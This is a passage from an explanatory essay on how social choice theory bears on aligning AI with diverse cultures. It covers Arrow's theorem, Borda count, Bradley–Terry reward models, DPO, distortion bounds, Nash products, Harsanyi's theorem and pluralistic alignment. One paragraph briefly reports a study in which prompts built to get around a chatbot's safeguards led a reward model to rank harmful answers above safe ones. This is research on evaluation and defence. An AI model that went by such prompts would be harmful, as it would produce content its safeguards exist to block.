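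Adding options in which one of the other four children dies instead can bring out the difference. Each of the four would find losing a single toy trivial compared with that. Independence prevents a rule from using this information when it ranks x against y.

Rankings contain a crude version of the same information. Under the Borda count, a voter who prefers B to A gives B a lead of one point, plus one more for every option ranked between them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a weaker form of independence that the Borda count satisfies. Under this condition, the result for A and B may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many options the voter places between them.

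In the example, two cultures place C between B and A, so each gives B a lead of two points. The other three place nothing between A and B, so each gives A a lead of one. Using the Borda count amounts to assuming that B's supporters care twice as much. That may be reasonable if C is a real compromise for them, but if C is merely B in slightly different words, the extra point comes only from how somebody drew up the list.

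### Independence from the menu

Peitler and Schlag separate conditions about removing an option from conditions about changing people's opinions of it. Arrow's own version of independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from the pairwise version used today, requires the group's choice from a menu of available options to depend only on people's preferences among those options. Arrow also assumed that a single group ranking determines the choice from every menu. Peitler and Schlag call this assumption menu independence. It means that removing an option from the menu doesn't change the group's ranking of the remaining options.

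The Borda count can violate either condition, depending on how a developer applies it. Suppose the assistant has to give some advice, so only A and B are available.

- If the developer counts points for A and B only, A wins by three to two. This follows Arrow's version of independence, because opinions about C play no part. It violates menu independence, because B would overtake A if C became available.
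- If the developer counts points for all three answers anyway, B beats A by seven to six. The ranking is now the same for every menu, but it depends on opinions about an answer that nobody can choose.

Amartya Sen gave an example of why the set of available options might matter. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a fruit basket but take one if there are two. The guest isn't being inconsistent, because taking the last apple deprives somebody else of it. Similarly, people might find it more intrusive for an assistant to urge someone to move when staying silent was also an option.

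Peitler and Schlag prove that slightly weakening either condition makes aggregation possible. Their other requirements are stronger than Arrow's. Both the voters and the group must have consistent preferences over lotteries, such as an even chance of A or C. The rule must treat all voters alike and rank x above y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y. With these requirements and enough possible options (14 are enough for five voters), each way of weakening the conditions leaves exactly one rule.

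Both rules scale each voter's preferences from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then add them up. The scale covers only the available options if the developer weakens menu independence, and all possible options if the developer weakens Arrow's independence condition instead.

Suppose three of five cultures favour A and find B as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. On a scale that covers all three answers, they value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. The other two cultures value B at 1 and A at 0, so B beats A by 4.7 to 3 in total. If the scale covers only A and B, each culture gives its favourite 1 and the other answer 0, so A wins by three to two, as it would in a majority vote.

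Someone still has to decide which options count as possible. Suppose the three cultures can imagine an answer D so bad that the gap between A and D is ten times the gap between A and C. Including D shrinks the difference between A and B on their scale from 0.1 to 0.01, so they have less influence over the choice between A and B.

According to Peitler and Schlag, Sen showed in 1993 that the pairwise condition in the usual statement of Arrow's theorem leads to an impossibility even without menu independence. Both of Peitler and Schlag's rules violate the pairwise condition.

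### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn annotators' choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that people choose answer x over answer y with probability

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r(x) is the score of x. Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

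The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the loss

L = −Σ log P(winner beats loser),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the model gives an answer a 73% chance and it wins, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it loses, the comparison adds 1.31.

The model suits a single judge who sometimes makes mistakes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also suits a group of people trying to estimate the same truth, but not people who disagree because they have different values. The training data normally don't identify who made each choice, so a disagreement between cultures looks like one judge's inconsistency.

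### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that preference training implicitly uses the Borda count. Their theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that the scores given to answers can take any values.

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This happens only when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If x has a higher score than y, the model predicts that x will do better than y against each of the other answers and will win more than half of its comparisons with y. The predicted total is therefore higher for x, and so is the actual total. Each voter gives an answer one win for every answer ranked below it, so the actual totals are the Borda points.

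Developers often add a small penalty for large scores, because otherwise the best-fitting scores can be infinite, for example if one answer wins every comparison. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty adds a term to each answer's predicted win rate, proportional to that answer's score. The order of the answers stays the same.

Across the five cultures, A wins six times, B seven and C two. If we set C's score to 0, the best fit without a penalty scores A at 1.24 and B at 1.55.

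| Comparison | Cultures that prefer the first answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, and for A against B they rank the wrong answer higher, but they add up to the right totals. A is the first choice of three of the five cultures and beats both other answers by majority vote, yet a model trained to maximise these scores would learn to urge people to stay. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher.

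Like the Borda count, the scores also break independence when C stays on the list. If the two cultures that rank the answers B, C, A swapped C and A, then A would have eight wins to B's seven and get the higher score, even though both would still rank B above A.

Preference training is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It meets the other four conditions, as the Borda count does, when scores are unrestricted and all pairs are compared equally often.

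Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces the score with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probabilities, multiplied by a constant. The Borda order therefore determines which answers' probabilities grow by the largest factor, but not which answer is most likely after training. Suppose the original model gives answer A, which urges people to move, 80% of the time and each of the other two answers 10% of the time. With a constant of 1, training on the five cultures' comparisons raises B from 10% to 14%, the largest relative increase, but A is still the most likely answer at 83%.

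The Stanford chapter's derivation shows only that DPO increases an answer's probability by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher. It does not support the chapter's claim that the increase is proportional to the score. In the example, B has 3.5 times as many wins as C, but the factor by which B's probability grows is 4.7 times C's.

### The choice of answers and annotators

Annotators rarely compare all pairs equally often. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from a model, wins against the model's common answers count for more than wins against rare ones. In the example of the five cultures, B's win rate against C (silence) is 40 percentage points higher than A's. Against the other answers, A's win rate is 10 points higher, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win. A therefore gets the highest score if silence makes up less than a fifth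 of the answers drawn, and B does if it makes up more.

A developer can change the result of preference training without changing anyone's opinion, by using a different model to write the answers. Stanford's chapter warns that annotation systems may show people too many long or controversial answers, and that this changes the implicit voting rule.

Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotators, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance initially got the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the ones about art came first.

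Their remedy is to represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and to weight each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Near-copies then divide one weight between them. With these weights, the copies barely changed the scores for Paris. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, so it shows that duplicates can matter but not how often they do. The method also depends on how someone chooses to measure similarity.

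The mix of annotators also matters. If some annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, and they compare all pairs equally often, A gets the highest score only if more than two thirds of the annotators prefer it. In a majority vote, A would need just over half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. Its answers become slightly more convenient for most users, but they leave out information that poorer students badly need. The Borda count does not prevent this, because it measures how strongly people prefer one option to another only by how many other options they rank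 between the two.

### When training overrides a unanimous preference

Preference training respects unanimity if it can give each answer any score. Real reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate each score from the answer's features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. This resembles the last step of a typical reward model, which turns a long list of numbers representing the text into one score.

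They prove that with such scores, the usual loss and a wide range of similar ones can violate Pareto efficiency. A simplified version of their example has six answers: A, B, C and a slightly reworded version of each, A′, B′ and C′. Three cultures rank them A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The other two rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. So all five prefer C′ to C.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
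| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.999 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.999 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Of the 15 pairs of answers, 12 involve large differences in features, and these mostly determine the weights. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight close to zero. C′ has slightly less of the first feature than C, so it scores slightly lower, even though all five cultures prefer it. Weights that ranked C′ above C would fit the other comparisons worse.

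By the same theorem, training can also violate pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the rule to adopt the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking and some set of weights can produce it. In the example, the majority's ranking is that of the three cultures, and some set of weights can produce it, but training still puts C above C′.

Ge and colleagues also tried a loss based only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair. It satisfies majority consistency but can violate Pareto efficiency, as can any rule for weighted sums that uses only this information. They therefore designed a rule that first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top down, choosing for each the answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes among those that some set of weights could put there.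 This rule satisfies both conditions, and a computer can run it reasonably fast.

Their results are theoretical, as they stress, and don't show how often actual reward models override unanimous preferences. Developers usually also train the part of the model that produces the features, which gives them more freedom than fixed features allow. But the theorem does show that a model may not follow a preference even when every culture shares it.

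### How far training can fall short of the best average

Another way to judge preference training is by how satisfied it leaves people on average. This requires adding up different people's satisfaction, which Arrow thought meaningless. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the scores rank answers by average satisfaction if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. In general, however, comparisons don't contain enough information to work out the averages.

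Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose. In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve to the average value that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the average value that was possible.

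The bounds depend on a number β, which is higher when people more reliably choose the answer they value more. The table gives approximate bounds for large β. RLHF normally keeps the trained model close to the original one, and the last column shows the effect of such a limit.

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
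| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning trains the model towards a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. According to the last row of the table, no method can guarantee more than Nash learning does if each person makes only one comparison.

Suppose people choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the exact bound for Nash learning is 2.34, so people get at least 43% of the best possible average. For RLHF without a limit, the bound is the square of that, about 5.5, which guarantees only 18% of the best average.

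Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues describe a small minority that values one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority values that answer at 0 and the others only slightly. If the groups have the right sizes, every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. The minority's favourite has the highest average value, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

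The exponential bound for RLHF comes from a failure of independence, in which the choice between two answers depends on comparisons with a third that the model hardly ever gives. Suppose that annotators mostly compare A and B with C, but the limit lets the model give C only very rarely, so training can only shift the model between A and B. Nearly everyone values A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority values B highly. Both answers usually lose to C, but the minority chooses B over C so reliably that B wins slightly more of these comparisons than A. B therefore gets a higher score, and training moves the model towards B, although the average value of A is far higher.

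In this example, the answers that annotators compare are very different from the ones the original model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match. If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large. All these figures are worst cases. A method with low distortion may still neglect a minority, because distortion measures only average utility.

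The same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model may satisfy users less on average than a lower-ranked one. Because the ranking can depend on which models the site pairs, they are also concerned that it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Proposals for better aggregation

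Some researchers have tried to make familiar reward models violate fewer conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for scores that are weighted sums of features. The algorithm violated Pareto efficiency and majority consistency less often than the usual Bradley–Terry fit, and it works with incomplete rankings and majority cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the same conditions in a distance-based model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the study of distortion to groups, which matters for cultures because the average result can be good even when the result for one culture is bad.

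Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the answer. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of tests. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its estimated range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer could use the same method to find answers that people in some cultures like and people in others reject, though favouring the low end of the range is a choice about how to treat disagreement.

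*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces the implicit Borda count with an explicit vote. The method learns a small set of basic reward functions and represents each annotator as a weighted combination of them. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can inspect the votes, change the rule, or add jurors as values change, without retraining the whole system. In a test with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could each substantially affect the outcome.

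Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result. This is useful when a language model writes the answers, since it tends to produce clusters of similar ones. For the five cultures, instant runoff chooses A, which most of them rank first. But instant runoff doesn't satisfy independence either. If four jurors rank the answers A > B > C, three rank them C > B > A, and two rank them B > A > C, instant runoff eliminates B and then chooses A over C by six to three. Without C, B would have beaten A by five to four.

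## Using strength of preference and limits on disagreement

The voting rules discussed so far use only rankings, or comparisons that carry much the same information. Developers may be able to use more information, because a system that talks to millions of people might learn how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Cultures may also disagree in fewer ways than Arrow assumed, in which case a rule wouldn't have to handle every possible profile. Either possibility would remove one of the theorem's premises.

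### Why numbers alone don't help

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that each voter gives every option a number, called a utility, instead of just a place in a ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over with little change. Independence, for example, now requires that the group's ranking of x and y depend only on the numbers voters give to x and y.

Suppose culture 1 gives 10 to answer A, which urges the person to move, 4 to a balanced answer, which sets out the case for moving and the case for staying, and 1 to answer B, which urges the person to stay. The gap between A and the balanced answer is twice the gap between the balanced answer and B, which a ranking couldn't express. But the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Culture 1 could have written 100, 40 and 10, or 20, 14 and 11, and conveyed the same thing.

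Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds with numbers of this kind if nobody can compare one voter's scale with another's. When a rule ranks A against B, independence lets it use only each voter's numbers for those two options. A different zero and unit would turn culture 1's 10 and 1 into 1,000 and 999, or into any other two numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore use only which number is higher, and a ranking already gives that information. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that the size of one gap is meaningful only in comparison with another gap on the same scale. That comparison requires a third option, which independence excludes.

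In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) notes that even rough comparisons between voters, such as the judgement that culture 2 is worse off with A than culture 1 is with B, are enough to escape the impossibility. The kind of comparison limits the choice of rule. Roberts reports that if a developer can compare only gains and losses, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions ranks options by a weighted sum of utilities, and equal treatment of voters makes the weights equal. If the developer can compare only levels of well-being, equal treatment and a mild fairness condition lead to maximin, which ranks options by how well the worst-off voter does.

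Grades are another way to compare levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes median grading, which ranks each option by its middle grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In this example, the cultures' grades match their usual rankings of ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Answer | Culture 1 | Culture 2 | Culture 3 | Median grade |
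|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (move) | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B (stay) | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| C (no advice) | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

B comes first, and the majority cycle disappears. But this result depends on the cultures meaning the same thing by "good". If culture 1 graded more strictly and called A good and B only acceptable, all three medians would be "acceptable", even though culture 1 still ranked the options in the same order. According to the encyclopedia, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's holds again if voters may have very different thresholds for each grade.

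### Adding and multiplying

Now let culture 2 value A at 1, the balanced answer at 4 and B at 10. A developer could add or multiply the two cultures' numbers. Multiplying gives the Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash used in his theory of bargaining. The last two columns show what happens if culture 2 triples all its numbers.

| Answer | Values for cultures 1 and 2 | Sum | Product | Sum after tripling | Product after tripling |
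|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| Balanced | 4, 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| B | 1, 10 | 11 | 10 | 31 | 30 |

At first A and B tie under the sum, with the balanced answer last. After the tripling, B wins easily and A is last. The products all triple, so their order stays the same. A developer who multiplies the scores doesn't need to know how many of culture 2's points are worth one of culture 1's.

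The product needs a fixed zero point instead. If culture 2 adds 10 to each of its numbers, the products become 110 for A, 56 for the balanced answer and 20 for B, so A wins. The sums all rise by 10 and keep their order. The numbers must also be positive. Otherwise, an answer that both cultures value at −3 would get a product of 9 and beat one that both value at 2.

In bargaining theory, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. For cultures sharing an assistant, it isn't obvious what failure would mean: they might keep the existing model, have no assistant at all, or each build their own. Suppose culture 2 could build its own, and that this raises its zero by 0.9 points. Its values for A, the balanced answer and B fall to 0.1, 3.1 and 9.1, and the products become 1, 12.4 and 9.1. The balanced answer still wins, but B is now far ahead of A, because a culture with a good alternative has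 more bargaining power. Many people would consider bargaining power a poor basis for deciding what an assistant should tell everyone.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, shows that social choice doesn't strictly require either a common unit or a breach of independence. If every utility is positive and each voter's scale has a fixed zero, some rules satisfy the counterparts of all of Arrow's other conditions. Under further technical assumptions, these are exactly the rules that multiply the voters' utilities after raising each to a positive power. But Baccelli also argues that a fixed zero introduces another way to compare voters. If two cultures' scales both have one, we can meaningfully say that A is ten times as good as B for culture 1 but only a tenth as good for culture 2.

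He takes a similar view of rules that give up independence, such as the Borda count or scaling each voter's utilities from 0 to 1. These rules use the other options to make voters' preferences comparable. Arrow accepted in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

Sums, products and maximin belong to one family. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, describe an AI policymaker that would choose taxes and public spending to maximise a power mean of people's utilities,

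W = ((u₁^q + … + u_N^q)/N)^(1/q).

Here u₁ to u_N are the utilities of N people. With q = 1 this is the average, which ranks options as the sum does. As q approaches 0 it ranks them as the product does, and as q falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. In the example with the original numbers, the balanced answer wins whenever q is below about 0.36. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave q open because it depends on which comparisons are meaningful. They define an aligned system as one that maximises expected social welfare over time, so their definition is incomplete until someone chooses q.

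### Which method people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to imagine a health department choosing among three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and to pick the "best compromise". In one case, the first proposal would save two groups $101 each per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the other has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

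When the methods disagreed, people preferred the product. With charts, they chose its proposal 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the type of chart, and the sum's proposal 11% to 18% of the time. Without charts, they chose the product's proposal 54% of the time and the sum's 17%. The product also did better than maximin and a version of the sum that penalized inequality.

The results without charts are less convincing than they look. In control cases where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, participants chose it only 42% of the time, which suggests that many struggled with the bare numbers. GPT-4 also preferred the product when the two methods favoured different proposals, but in most of the main control conditions it did no better than chance at picking the proposal both methods favoured.

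All the participants were adults in the United States, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the product to settle differences between cultures. The experiment also stated everyone's benefits on a common scale, in dollars, minutes, days or years of life. It shows how people think known benefits should be shared out, but nobody had to work out how much one group cared compared with another.

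Moore and colleagues also applied both methods to existing data on moral judgements. The methods disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from a collection of everyday dilemmas, and in 0.7% of cases based on a well-known experiment about self-driving cars. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers turned the data into numbers, but they suggest that the choice between adding and multiplying often makes no difference.

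### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to favour sums. It concerns lotteries, such as an even chance of A or B. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

- Each voter ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
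- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using numbers of its own.
- If every voter finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some voter also strictly prefers it, the group does too.

The group's utility for each option is therefore a weighted sum of the voters' utilities. The last premise makes all the weights positive, as *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* (2018) notes.

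In the example, a coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 5.5 for each culture, so both prefer it to the balanced answer, which they value at 4. But A and B each have a product of 10, so the toss has an expected product of 10, while the balanced answer has a product of 16. An assistant that maximised the expected product would give the balanced answer, even though both cultures prefer the toss.

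The developer could instead multiply the two expected utilities. The toss then scores 30.25 and wins. But A and B still score 10 each, so the group prefers the toss to either of its possible results. A ranking by expected utility can't produce this preference, because an average can't be higher than all the values being averaged.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. The essay argues that such a system must maximise a weighted sum, because otherwise it could make a choice that is worse for everyone. A commenter replied with a case where one party wants the universe turned into paper clips and another wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance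 of winning. An even lottery would be better for both, while choosing either outcome outright would leave one party with nothing. Someone who favours the lottery because it is fair has to reject Harsanyi's second premise, and rejecting it seems reasonable. A developer might likewise want the assistant to alternate between A and B because always giving either one would be unfair.

Those who accept all the premises still have to choose the weights. With equal weights, A and B tie at 11. If culture 2 has three times the weight of culture 1, B wins by 31 to 13, as it did when culture 2 tripled its numbers. The theorem allows any positive weights, even a million to one. It also concerns only one fixed profile of preferences, so the weights can differ between profiles, and the theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's.

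Scholars also disagree about what the utilities measure. Culture 1's value of 4 means it finds the balanced answer as good as a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that this describes an attitude to gambles, which may differ from how much good the answer does. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to use this one. This reply supports calling the result utilitarian, but it doesn't give a developer a way to compare the two cultures' scales.

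### Whether a machine could compare cultures

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley suggests in passing, without argument, that AI systems might escape the ban on comparing people's preferences. Developers are free to build a system that makes such comparisons, but making them correctly is difficult.

More data about people's choices won't solve this problem, because a culture that values the three answers at 1, 4 and 10 makes exactly the same choices, including choices between lotteries, as one that values them at 3, 12 and 30.

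Reward models from preference training produce numerical scores, but these may not measure strength of preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of the scores comes from an assumption about how reliably people choose. Suppose culture 1's annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, while culture 2's pick B over A 95% of the time. Models fitted to each group would put A ahead by 1 point for culture 1 and B ahead by about 3 for culture 2. Adding the scores would treat culture 2 as caring about three times as much, when its annotators might just be more experienced or less willing to depart from the expected answer.

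Other evidence can help. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparing utility between people, partly by using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. Roberts suggests estimating utilities from facts such as income and health, though he accepts that this involves some conjecture. A machine could combine far more of this evidence than a person, and might detect that advice to stay causes some users real distress while others merely find it old-fashioned. It would still need an assumption about how these signs relate to how much people care, and the signs may differ between cultures.

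The comparison doesn't have to be exact. Sen gives the example of Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans, even though nobody can put everyone's utilities on one precise scale. In the two-culture example, suppose a developer is sure only that each culture's unit is worth less than twice the other's. The balanced answer then has a lower sum than either A or B, so a developer who wants to maximise the sum can rule it out. To choose between A and B, the developer has to know which culture's unit is worth more.

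Comparisons between whole cultures are harder to interpret than comparisons between people, because Ng's unit is something a person feels, and a culture has no feelings apart from its members'. If a machine could compare individuals, it could add up their utilities, and cultures would no longer need to be the voters. Once strength of preference counts, people also have a reason to exaggerate it, as culture 2 would by tripling its numbers. A system that learns from what people say or do gives them a reason to say or do whatever will influence it, though Eckersley thought AI might avoid the problem of incentives too.

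### When the options lie along a line

The other way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to drop the unrestricted domain. The best-known restriction allows only single-peaked profiles, in which the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voters can have different favourites, but the same arrangement has to work for all of them.

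The answers about moving abroad could be ordered from encouraging the move (A) through silence (C) to opposing it (B). With three options, a strict ranking is single-peaked if the middle option isn't last. The rankings of cultures 2 (BCA) and 3 (CAB) are single-peaked, but that of culture 1 (ABC) isn't, because it puts silence last. A different order wouldn't help, since each answer is some culture's last choice.

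If culture 1 changed its ranking to ACB, the cycle would disappear. C would beat both A and B, and A would beat B, each by two to one, so the group's ranking would be C, A, B.

This works for any odd number of voters with strict rankings. When the voters are lined up from left to right by their favourites, the middle voter and everyone further right prefer the middle voter's favourite to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The same argument covers options to the right, so the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Once it is removed, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so repeating the process gives a second place, then a third, and so on. The result is a complete ranking without cycles.

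With an even number of cultures, ties can make the majority ranking inconsistent. If one culture ranks the answers CAB and another BCA, A ties with B and B ties with C, but both cultures prefer C to A. One remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. Here, a phantom that ranked the answers CBA would make CBA the majority ranking. The developer would have to choose the phantom's ranking, and could use it to favour silence.

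Discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern, according to 2013 work by Christian List and colleagues that the encyclopedia cites. People can still disagree about the answer as long as they come to agree on what the question is about, such as how far an assistant should encourage someone to leave.

Consistent majorities are much less likely on some questions. Suppose three cultures vote on how to divide a budget for improving the assistant in their languages, and each cares only about its own share. An equal split loses to one that gives cultures 1 and 2 half each. That split loses to one that gives culture 2 two thirds and culture 3 one third. This loses to one that gives culture 1 one third and culture 3 two thirds. Whatever the split, two cultures can do better at the expense of the third. Sen makes this point with the division of a cake, and says that even the weakest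 conditions that guarantee consistent majorities are easily violated in practice.

### Why two dimensions are different

Cultures differ in more than one way. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to map countries on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Even if each culture prefers answers closer to its own position on such a map, majority voting can produce a cycle.

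The running example fits on a map like this, with different axes. The first coordinate measures how much weight an answer gives to family duty, and the second measures how far the assistant keeps out of private decisions. We can place answer A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 3), and culture 1 at (1, −1), culture 2 at (4, 1) and culture 3 at (1, 3). The table gives the squared distance from each culture to each answer.

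| Culture | A | B | C | Ranking, nearest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 17 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 8 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | 1 | C, A, B |

These are the rankings that produce the majority cycle. The proof for a line doesn't work on a plane, because cultures on a plane have no single order and therefore no middle culture.

If three answers A, B and C don't lie on a straight line, the map doesn't restrict how a culture can rank them. The points equally far from A and B form a line, and the other two pairs each give a line in the same way. The three lines cross at a single point and divide the map into six regions, one for each strict ranking. The six stretches of line between the regions give the rankings with one tie, and the crossing point gives the three-way tie. These are all 13 possible rankings of three options, so a culture could hold any of them, depending on where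 it was on the map, and Arrow's theorem applies in full to these three answers.

Majority voting becomes even less stable with more options. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that if voters prefer options closer to their own positions in a space with two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, unless the voters' positions are unusually symmetrical. This matters for language models because they can write answers at many points between A, B and C. Whoever chose the answers to vote on and the order of the votes would have a great deal of control over the result.

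### How often cycles occur

Majority voting can produce cycles, but it doesn't necessarily do so often. If all strict rankings of three options are equally likely, the chance of a cycle rises from just under 6% with three voters to about 9% with very many. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. That rate probably overstates how common cycles are, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains one.

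Survey data suggest a much lower figure. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann used American election surveys from 1970 to 2004 in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. They turned the ratings into rankings of three politicians at a time, and only 0.4% of the cases contained a cycle.

If cycles among cultures were that rare, a developer could use majority voting whenever it gave a ranking and the Borda count when it didn't. This rule would break independence, but only in comparisons involving a profile with a cycle. But the American figure may not apply to cultures, because it comes from large samples within one country, where many voters judge politicians on a single left-right scale. A vote among a few cultures would have far fewer voters and would cover separate questions, such as family duty and the proper role of a machine.

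Rankings like those OpenAI collected from people in 19 countries would allow a more direct test. A researcher could work out each country's majority ranking of the answers to a prompt, compare the countries, and count the cycles. A single survey question would not work as a starting point. If the researcher placed both the countries and the answers on a five-point scale of belief in family duty, and assumed that countries prefer the nearest answer, every ranking would be single-peaked by construction. With an odd number of countries and no ties, the researcher would never find a cycle, whatever people there thought of the answers.

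## Alternatives to one common ranking

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce one complete ranking for everybody, and a developer may not need such a ranking. The assistant could give different cultures different answers, or choose its answers at random. The developer could act only on preferences that nearly everyone shares, or follow principles instead of combining preferences. Each approach avoids the theorem but has drawbacks.

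### Different answers for different cultures

Pluralistic alignment means trying to make AI systems serve people with conflicting values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms it could take in a language model. One is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Response to the message about the job abroad | Main difficulty |
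|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | One reply with the case for moving, the case for staying and the case for deciding without a machine | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and a poor choice creates false balance |
| Steerable | Adopts a specified perspective | A for culture 1, B for culture 2, C for culture 3 | Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes |
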